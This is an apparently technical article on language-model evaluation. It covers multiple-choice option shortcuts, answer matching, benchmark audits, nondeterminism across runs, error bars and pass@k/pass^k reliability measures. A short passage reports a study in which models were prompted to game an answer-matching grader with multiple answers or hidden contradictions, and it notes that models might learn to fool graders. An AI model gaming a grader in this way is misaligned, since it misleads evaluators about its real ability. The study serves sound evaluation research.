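Ovcharov's figures do not show that the new version is as exploitable as the old one. He considers them equally exploitable because a score well below chance also contains information. A solver who knew that Sonnet's choice was usually wrong could avoid it and guess among the other three options. The key is one of those three 83.2% of the time, so the solver would score 83.2/3 = 27.7%, much closer to chance than the original 38.6%. A solver able to rank all four options might do better, but Ovcharov did not test this. The replacement introduced a new clue, because distractors chosen for their similarity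 to the question also resembled one another and made the key the odd one out. When he instead chose distractors that resembled the key, the clue reversed.

The four-option part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, avoided this problem by listing several statements in the stem and having the options refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the stem, slightly below chance, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with it. A solver who sees the stem can still use elimination, because knowing that statement ii is false rules out every option that includes it.

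### Distractors written by models

A model is a convenient source of distractors, but its style and habits may set them apart from a correct answer written by a person. Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 items. When shown only the options, Sonnet picked the correct answer 38.1% of the time with these distractors and 27.4% with the human-written originals. The sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but test-makers can easily avoid the risk by not using a model from a family they plan to test.

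Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for such clues more systematically in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below applies the correction for guessing.

| Test | Chance level | Options-only accuracy after training | Corrected for guessing |
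|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write its extra distractors, and the longer lists gave the trained model more clues to the answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to have fewer such problems, and models score lower on it when prompted with only the options. After training, however, Qwen3-4B chose the correct answer more often on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

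Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from the options of MMLU-Pro than from those of MMLU. This is compatible with Qwen3-4B's score of 41% on MMLU-Pro's options after training, because Raman and colleagues did not train their models to look for clues. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23%. The trained score shows how much information the options contain, while the untrained score is closer to what a model uses in an ordinary test. Reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's, so harder distractors do not reliably stop models from using the options to find the answer.

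### Free answers matched to a reference

Removing the options prevents all of these strategies, but the model's written answers then need grading. In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the key and the first model's answer, and decides whether the answer means the same as the key. This is easier than judging an answer without a key, because the grader does not have to solve the problem.

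Chandak and colleagues compared grading methods using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. They used difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program could check the free-form answers exactly. A small model that matched answers to the reference answer had an agreement of 0.97 with the program. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a grader when it had the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the correct option on questions that it got wrong in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were graded correctly, so the low figure reflects the difference between choosing an answer and producing one.

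Presenting each option separately and asking whether it is correct gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement between the two methods on individual questions was only 0.43. So two methods can give a model nearly the same score while differing on which questions it can answer.

People graded the free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), and the best matching models agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% without the options. Testing without options cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options.

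A model might try to get a higher score from the matcher by giving several answers or hiding a contradiction in a long reply. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, prompted models to do this and found that it usually lowered their scores. Strict right-or-wrong grading was harder to game than grading with partial credit. The choice of matcher mattered more. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, gave far higher scores than the other matchers and sometimes marked every answer in a group as correct. The study used only fixed prompts, so a model trained to score well with a matcher might do better.

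The main limitation is that many questions do not work without their options. For example, "Which of the following is a mammal?" would have thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they reviewed, and a larger share of the remaining questions were about science and mathematics.

### Auditing the items

Test-makers can instead keep the options and look for faulty items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks for three problems: items that are already online, items with shortcuts in the options, and items that break any of 19 rules educators use for writing questions.

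BenchMarker looks for shortcuts by having three models answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. It flags an item if the majority answer is correct but the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models chose the correct answer on 83% of items without seeing the question, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. Its judge agreed with people on 82% of a sample of shortcut decisions.

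The lower figure depends on treating a correctly guessed question as harmless. But BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model might have memorized a question instead of working it out, and the shortcut check cannot distinguish the two.

Models did not generally score higher on the flagged items in the ordinary test, and removing those items did not change the ranking of ten models. An appendix to *BenchMarker* reports that models scored much higher in the ordinary test on items they could answer from the options alone. These items were selected before any check of the guessed questions. The clues may have inflated the scores, or the items may be easy in both versions of the test.

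Writing errors had more effect. Removing items that broke two or more rules changed some models' rankings by up to two places. The audit also found that repairs can cause new faults. It flagged a distractor as correct on 22% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 10% of MMLU items. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a distractor. When GPT-5.2 rewrote faulty TruthfulQA items, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error.

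### Why keep multiple choice?

Multiple choice allows exact grading. Once a program has extracted the letter, anyone can compare it with the key and get the same result. Extraction can go wrong, but an evaluator can correct the program and rerun it on the same replies.

Grading a free answer requires judging what it means. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) used a panel of three models to grade free answers and a fixed rule to grade most multiple-choice replies. On a sample of 200 replies, the grades matched human grades about 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a 20-point difference between two models, but it may not be enough to separate Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, which were 0.1 points apart on SimpleBench, unless the grading errors affect both equally.

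Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about the day's news with five answer options and with none. Without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average and the weaker systems lost the most, but the ranking stayed the same. But Chandak and colleagues found that several of their 17 models changed rank. The chatbots' multiple-choice scores in the main news study ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%, so their order was less likely to change than that of closely matched models.

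Test-makers can reduce the help from the options and still grade exactly, either by withholding the options until the model has finished reasoning or by using answer pooling to make elimination harder. Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's options-only accuracy, corrected for its letter preferences, beside its ordinary score. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer matching, in which another model does the grading, because a model that does well only under answer matching may have learned to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

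## How many runs does an accuracy claim need?

Even with exact grading, a model can score differently each time it takes the same test. The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on what the score is for. More runs keep making a claim about one fixed set of questions more precise, but they soon stop improving a claim about questions of that kind in general.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

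Random sampling of tokens is the most familiar reason that results differ between runs. Even at temperature zero, though, the probabilities can change slightly because computers round their sums.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies the main reason as changes in batch size, the number of requests processed together. A model's probabilities come from very long sums, which a graphics chip splits into parts, and the split can depend on the batch size. This can change the result because the computer rounds as it adds. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. The batch size changes with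 the number of other users, so the rounding can differ between runs.

The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

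Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already measured how much multiple-choice scores vary between identical runs. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral, ten times on each of eight tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by as much as 15 points. The paper also reports gaps of about 70 points, but these compare two hypothetical runs, one combining the best answer to each question from any of the ten runs and the other combining the worst. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, the results did not vary.

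Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. The model wrote a different word each time, and everything after it could differ too. They tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 points on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, which round much less than the usual 16-bit ones, these figures fell to zero and 0.12.

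A model's output text can change without changing its final answer. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched six models between two 16-bit number formats, and the text changed on 49 to 100% of prompts. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the server load, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

vLLM and SGLang, the two programs used in that experiment and others like it, now have modes meant to prevent this variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes against a strict standard that requires the same prompt and settings to give identical numbers at every step, whatever else the server is doing. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B. The modes are also slow. Xin and colleagues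 measured delays per token of about 1.6 to 10 times the normal level, compared with 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests but only about 415 after the addition of one request that had to be reproducible, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

Reproducible software lets someone else check a score, but it does not make the score more representative. If a rounding difference could have changed an answer, fixing the rounding only determines which answer the model gives.

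#### Changes to the model itself

The provider of a hosted model may also change it between runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 access points from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system people use.

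Five runs spread over a month might reveal a change to the model that five runs in one afternoon would miss, but their average could then combine results from two different models. Evaluators therefore need to record the date and time of each run as well as the model's name.

### Two kinds of error

Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly in one run. The score for that run is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5 and zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If the runs are independent, the average score over k runs has variance p(1 − p)/k.

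Questions also differ in difficulty. If test-makers draw n questions at random from a large pool, they may happen to draw an easy set or a hard one, which adds the variance of p between questions. Writing E for the average over questions, the variance of the score is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k] / n.

A claim about only these n questions involves no luck in the draw, so Var(p) drops out and leaves

E(p(1 − p)) / (nk).

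*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for sampled questions and applies it to language models. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the value it estimates.

Suppose a model has a mean success rate of 0.80 on a test with 213 questions, like SimpleBench, and that Var(p) is 0.10 and E(p(1 − p)) is 0.06. These add up to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, the variance of a single answer to a randomly drawn question. With one run, the standard error for questions of this kind is √(0.16/213), or 2.7 points. With five runs, it is √((0.10 + 0.06/5)/213), or 2.3 points.

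| Runs | Standard error for questions of this kind | Standard error for these 213 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 0.75 points |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 0.38 points |
| No limit | 2.2 points | 0 |

A range of about two standard errors on either side of an estimate should include the true value 95% of the time. After five runs, an evaluator can say that the model averages 80%, give or take 1.5 points, on these 213 questions with this prompt and these settings. The margin is 4.5 points for the broader claim that the model correctly answers about 80% of everyday trick questions. Even that margin is valid only if the 213 questions resemble a random draw from all such questions, and test-makers usually write or select them instead.

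Adding questions helps with the broader claim more than adding runs does. One run on 304 questions would give the same standard error, 2.3 points, as five runs on 213. The single run takes 304 answers instead of 1,065, but someone has to write another 91 good questions.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,065 answers as independent, even though five answers to the same question give little information about whether the next question is hard. The mistake gives a standard error of √(0.16/1,065), or 1.2 points, which is about half the correct figure for accuracy on new questions and well above the correct figure for accuracy on these questions.

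#### Estimating the parts

One run is enough to estimate the error for questions of this kind, because the formula for that error needs only the total of 0.16, which can be calculated from the score. But one run isn't enough to tell how much of that total comes from chance in the model's answers, because a question that the model got right once might have a p of 1 or 0.6.

With k runs of each question, where k is at least 2, the evaluator can multiply each question's share of correct answers by its share of wrong answers, and then by k/(k − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. A question answered correctly in four of five runs contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20. The average over all questions estimates E(p(1 − p)).

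Questions that share a passage need another adjustment, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that this adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

#### Why not set the temperature to zero?

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. If a model's values of p on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and E(p(1 − p)) is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, apart from rounding effects, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. E(p(1 − p)) falls to zero, but Var(p) rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

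The error from one run is the same in both cases, but repeated runs can reduce the variance, towards 1/12, only at the original temperature. Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the mean. If the values of p are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model averages 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero.

If a model answers without reasoning first, the probability it assigns to the correct letter can serve as p, so repeated runs are unnecessary. For models that reason first, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs and reporting error bars. If only one run at temperature zero is feasible, they recommend using 32-bit numbers.

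### A limit on what repetition can do

In the worked example, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error for new questions by only 21%, from 2.7 to 2.2 points. Five runs already reduce it by 16%. The maximum reduction depends on the ratio of E(p(1 − p)) to Var(p), so it varies by test and model.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the benefit of repeated runs on programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, using two prompts and running each prompt five times, and submitted all 15,840 programs to the site's automatic judge. Unlimited repetition could narrow the intervals for accuracy on new problems by at most 23% for the model whose answers varied most, and by 14% for the median model. On average, a model passed or failed the same problem all five times in 79.7% of cases, so further runs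 would add little information for most problems.

These problems were not multiple-choice, and most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.3. Repetition might help more at a higher temperature, or with more questions of middling difficulty. But the amount it can help is limited on any test where questions differ in difficulty.

Treating all the answers as independent produced intervals of the wrong width, as the worked example predicts. For the median model, they were about half the correct width for accuracy on new problems and about twice the correct width for accuracy on the 99 problems themselves. With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on their leaderboard.

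They also worked out how to divide a budget between writing questions and repeating them. The best number of runs for estimating performance on new questions is

k = √[(E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p)) × (cost of a new question / cost of an answer)].

In the worked example, five runs are the best choice if a new question costs about 42 times as much as an answer. If questions cost no more than answers, the formula would give a value below one, so the evaluator should run each question once and spend the rest of the budget on more questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial with two or three runs to estimate the two variances before deciding whether to add more.

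#### When one run picks the wrong winner

On a fixed set of questions, more runs keep improving the accuracy estimate and may be needed to tell which system is better. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models, and also ten reasoning strategies for a single model, such as having it explore several partial solutions before choosing one. They ran each set-up 30 times on six tasks. On HotpotQA, the leading strategy outscored one of its closest competitors in only 77% of paired runs. o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%.

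With one run of each strategy, the better one would therefore fail to score higher about 23% of the time. If run scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each would raise the better strategy's chance of scoring higher from 77% to about 95%.

In a selection of set-ups, scores varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that the random choice of tokens is not the main source of this variation.

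They also divided the variation in all the results among its causes. Repeating a run accounted for only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. These figures can understate the effect of reruns because they cover only shifts that raise or lower a whole run. When a model gets a question right in one run and wrong in the next, the change falls into the unexplained part, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. The corresponding share in the worked example is 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%.

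### A perfect score on the LSAT

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (April 2026), Bonmu Ku tested eight reasoning models on the entrance exam for American law schools. The main test was the April 2025 exam, whose 77 five-option questions appeared after the models' training data ended. A larger set had 1,037 questions from ten older exams, which the models might have seen in training.

Each model answered every question with three different prompts. The plain prompt just asked for the answer. The expert prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method to follow. The short prompt told it to reply with only a letter. Ku then shuffled the options once, in the same way for every model. Finally, Ku collected five new answers to each question and took a majority vote. The results for the 77 questions were as follows, in percent:

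| Model | Plain | Expert | Short | Shuffled | First of five | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
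| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 59.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly with the plain prompt, which is the perfect score in the paper's title. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with each of the other two prompts. Test takers can get the exam's top mark of 180 even with one mistake, so GPT-5, which made one, would have received it too.

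Kimi's scores of 100%, 98.7% and 96.1% correspond to 77, 76 and 74 right answers. On the larger set, it scored 97.2%, 96.5% and 97.0% with the same three prompts. If its mean success rate on the 77 questions is 97.2% and its answers are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is at most

0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 11%.

This is the maximum chance, and it applies only if all the questions are equally hard for the model. If their difficulty varies around the same mean, the chance is lower. For example, a model that always missed two of the questions would never get a perfect score, however reliable it was on the other 75.

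The result is less surprising than an 11% chance suggests, because Ku tested eight models with three prompts each. If the two sets are equally hard, repeating the calculation for each combination, using its score on the larger set, gives an expected total of about 3.2 perfect scores, and there were three. The models are clearly very good at the LSAT, but the results do not show that any of them has a 100% success rate.

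The usual standard error formula cannot express this uncertainty, because for a perfect score it gives √(1 × 0/77), or zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such formulas work for tests with thousands of questions but not for small ones. Calculating the probability directly shows that a model that answered each question correctly 96.2% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

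#### Did the prompt make a difference?

DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B's scores varied the most between prompts, from 53.2% with the plain prompt to 70.1% with the short one. The differences among its three scores were statistically significant (p = 0.01). But on the larger set it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the apparent effect disappeared. With eight models, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will reach a p-value of 0.01 by luck.

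Ku could show with the larger set that the prompts changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two points. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, which may just mean that the test is too small.

GPT-5's score changed more when Ku collected new answers than when the prompt or option order changed. On the 1,037 questions, it scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with the three prompts and 98.7% with shuffled options, but 97.3% in the first of the five new runs. The drop of roughly 13 to 16 questions could reflect chance, different settings or a change to the hosted model, and an evaluator cannot distinguish these explanations with only one run under each condition.

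#### Order effect or noise?

When Ku shuffled the options in the larger set, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158. Its accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, but its result changed on 30% of the questions. GPT-5's result changed on only five. Because the small model's gains and losses were nearly equal, Ku suggests that its answers vary at random and do not depend on the position of the options.

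But a model that picks the first option whenever it is unsure would also produce balanced changes, because shuffling moves the correct answer into first place about as often as out of it.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator again needs repeated runs in the original order. The probability that the model gets a question right in one such run and wrong in another is 2p(1 − p). In the worked example, this averages 2 × 0.06 = 12%, or about 26 of the 213 questions. If 26 results change after a shuffle, there is no sign of an order effect, but if 60 change, order probably matters.

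Ku's five new answers per question could provide this baseline if the options stayed in their original order. The evaluator would count how often two answers to the same question differ in correctness, then compare that rate with the 30% that changed after the shuffle. Also running several shuffled versions would be better still, because one shuffle may happen to help or hurt particular questions.

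#### What the votes corrected

The majority vote raised the scores of the six larger models by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the 1,037 questions. Ku concludes that these models usually repeat the same wrong answer in all five runs, so the vote cannot correct it.

The gains in accuracy look small mainly because the models made so few mistakes. GPT-5 got 28 questions wrong in the first of its five runs, and the vote corrected 18 of them without introducing any new errors. For the five strongest models together, the vote corrected 68 of 142 first-run errors, or 48%, so about half of their mistakes depended on the run.

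### Comparing two models question by question

Ku also switched off GPT-5's thinking phase, and its accuracy on the 1,037 questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5%. It is fairly clear that the lack of thinking caused the drop. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with thinking and three right only without it. If thinking made no difference, those 41 questions should have split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 38 to 3 would almost never happen by chance.

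A comparison of two models should use the same method. Suppose that model A answers eight more of the 213 questions correctly than model B in a single run, a lead of 3.8 points. Perhaps only A got nine of the questions right and only B got one right. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the same lead could also come from 30 questions that only A got right and 22 that only B got right, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone.

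Pairing also removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of questions, because a hard set of questions tends to lower both models' scores. Suppose models A and B both have the variances from the worked example and are run five times each. If an evaluator treats their scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference for new questions is √(2.3² + 2.3²), or 3.2 points. If the models' values of p have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces this to 2.4 points. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra answers.

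If a claim covers only these 213 questions, the choice of questions adds no sampling error, so pairing has none to remove. The standard error of the difference between the two models comes from their separate run-to-run variation and is √(0.75² + 0.75²), or 1.1 points.

If the top models on the SimpleBench leaderboard vary about as much as those in the example, Claude Fable 5.1's 3.0-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is nearly three standard errors on the test's own questions, so Fable 5.1 is probably better at those. For everyday reasoning questions in general, the lead is only about 1.25 standard errors, and a new set of questions could well reverse it.

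An evaluator would need around 2,200 runs of each model to show that Fable 5.1's 0.1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra Pro was real, even on the same 213 questions. No number of runs would show which model is better on new questions, because the choice of questions alone would leave a standard error of 2.2 points.

The number of questions also limits how reliably an evaluator can detect larger gaps. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a difference of a given size. An evaluator who runs each model five times needs about 1,080 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points at the usual 5% significance threshold, given the variances and correlation used here. With 213 questions, the smallest difference the evaluator could detect with the same 80% chance is 6.8 points with five runs per model and 9.0 points with one.

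## How is consistency across runs measured?

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they answer the same questions across runs. Some measures of consistency count correct answers, so they require an answer key. Others count only how often a model's answers match across runs, so they also work for questions with no known answer.

In the invented test of three six-option questions, the model answered B five times (correct), A five times (wrong) and then C, E, C, C and F, where C was correct. Eight measures give these results:

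| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AVG@5 | How accurate is the model in an average run? | 53.3% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | How often is the commonest of its five answers right? | 66.7% |
| pass@5 | On what share of questions is it right at least once? | 66.7% |
| pass^5 | On what share is it right every time? | 33.3% |
| Total agreement rate | On what share does it give the same answer every time? | 66.7% |
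| Pairwise agreement | How often do two of its runs match? | 76.7% |
| Share of the commonest answer | What part of its answers goes to its favorite option? | 86.7% |
| Entropy | How widely do its answers spread over the options? | 0.46 bits |

The measures in the last four rows do not use the answer key. On the third question, three of the five answers are C, so C has 60% of the answers and three of the ten possible pairs match. The entropy is the sum of −f log₂ f over the options, where f is the share of answers an option receives. Here it is 1.37 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for an even spread over six options. The table averages each measure over the three questions.

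*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using models in Southeast Asian languages, notes that pass@1 and pass^1 both equal the average accuracy with a single run. A majority vote usually selects the most common answer, even if it appears in less than half of the runs. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting Science Report 1* that 26 correct answers out of 100 can be enough to win the vote on a four-option question.

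If the evaluator shuffles the options between runs, all of these measures have to compare the content of the answers instead of their letters.

### Two models that average 80%

Suppose two models both average 80% on a long test. One, the variable model, has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run. The other, the fixed model, answers the same 80% of the questions correctly in every run and misses the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, whenever a model misses a given question, it picks the same distractor for that question.

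The variable model gets a question right five times running with probability 0.8⁵ = 32.8%. It misses the question all five times with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.03%. To win a majority vote, the key needs at least three of the five answers, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%.

| Measure over five runs | Variable model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| AVG@5 | 80% | 80% |
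| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 94% | 80% |
| Total agreement rate | 33% | 100% |

The two models are equally accurate when each question is asked once. If each question is asked five times and the most common answer is used, the variable model is better, because the fixed model's wrong answers win the vote every time. But the fixed model is better when the same question must be answered correctly every time it comes up, since it does this for 80% of the questions and the variable model for only a third.

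The variable model would do even better in the vote if its mistakes were spread across different wrong answers. With five equally tempting distractors, two correct answers can win against three different wrong ones, and the accuracy of the vote rises to about 98%.

These two models are the extreme cases. If the runs are independent, a model with average accuracy a has a pass^5 between a⁵ and a, and a pass@5 between a and 1 − (1 − a)⁵. Claude Fable 5.1, which averages 86.6% on SimpleBench, could therefore have a pass^5 anywhere from 49% to 86.6%. GPT-6 Astra averages three points less but could still be more reliable, and the published averages are not enough to determine which model is.

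*SEATauBench* divides pass^3 by the average accuracy and calls the result robustness. The same ratio over five runs is 41% for the variable model and 100% for the fixed one. The ratio needs to appear beside the accuracy, because a model that answers the same tenth of the questions correctly in every run and misses the rest also gets 100%.

### Estimating pass^k from more than k runs

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with τ-bench (tau-bench), which tests a model as a customer-service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools while following the company's rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

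An evaluator who has more than k runs can use all of them to estimate pass^k. If the model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, the estimate for that question is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only correct answers. As *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes, the evaluator then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

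If a model answers a question correctly in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only correct answers, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%. Nine correct runs would give 50%, and ten would give 100%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, the chance that five runs are all correct. Eight correct runs out of ten would give 0.8⁵ = 33%, which is correct if the true success rate is 80%. But the observed rate varies around the true one, and after taking the fifth power, overestimates add more than equally large underestimates subtract. With five runs per question, this shortcut would give the variable model an average of 48%, whereas the formula averages the correct 33%.

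Raising the whole test's average to the fifth power causes a different error. It gives 33% for the fixed model, whose pass^5 is 80%.

The corresponding estimate for pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as an average over all the groups of k runs that the evaluator could have drawn from the n observed. The same paper explains why developers look at the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. A large gap means that a model can produce solutions that it does not produce consistently, which may be a reason to train it further. But pass@k does not predict how well the model will do after that training, or set an upper limit.

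Lucky guesses also add a lot to the gap on multiple-choice tests. Someone who guesses at random in each run gets at least one of five runs right on 60% of six-option questions. With four options and ten runs, the figure is 94%. A pass@k score makes more sense when someone can check each attempt, for example by running a program's tests. Without an answer key, a person given five different answers to a multiple-choice question cannot tell which is correct.

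#### Reliability and the error bars

The measures also have a simple link to the standard errors of accuracy scores. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly in one run, pass^2 is the average of p² over the questions, so

average accuracy − pass^2 = E(p(1 − p)).

Average accuracy minus pass^2 gives the variance that repeated runs can reduce. In the 213-question example, the average was 80% and pass^2 was 74%, so this variance was 0.06. It is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for the variable model, which has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and zero for the fixed model, which answers the same 80% of questions correctly every time. Two runs of each question are therefore enough to estimate both how reliable a model is over two runs and how much further runs would improve the accuracy estimate.

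Scores for different values of k are not comparable, because pass^k can fall but not rise as k increases. The variable model scores 64% for two runs, 51% for three, 33% for five and 11% for ten.

### Counting answers that match

The total agreement rate comes from Atil and colleagues, who ran five models ten times at temperature zero. They calculate it once for the model's raw text and once for the answer that a program extracts from it. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but its ten replies to a question were never identical. The raw-text rate is useful to engineers whose software has to read the replies, but a multiple-choice score depends only on the extracted answer.

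What they call the best and worst possible accuracy are pass@10 and pass^10, calculated from the ten runs. On the 100 college mathematics questions from MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, the results were as follows:

| Model | Median accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 88% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.5% | 85% | 22% | 25% |
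| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.0% | 39% | 34% | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.5% | 75% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 50% | 4% | 22% |

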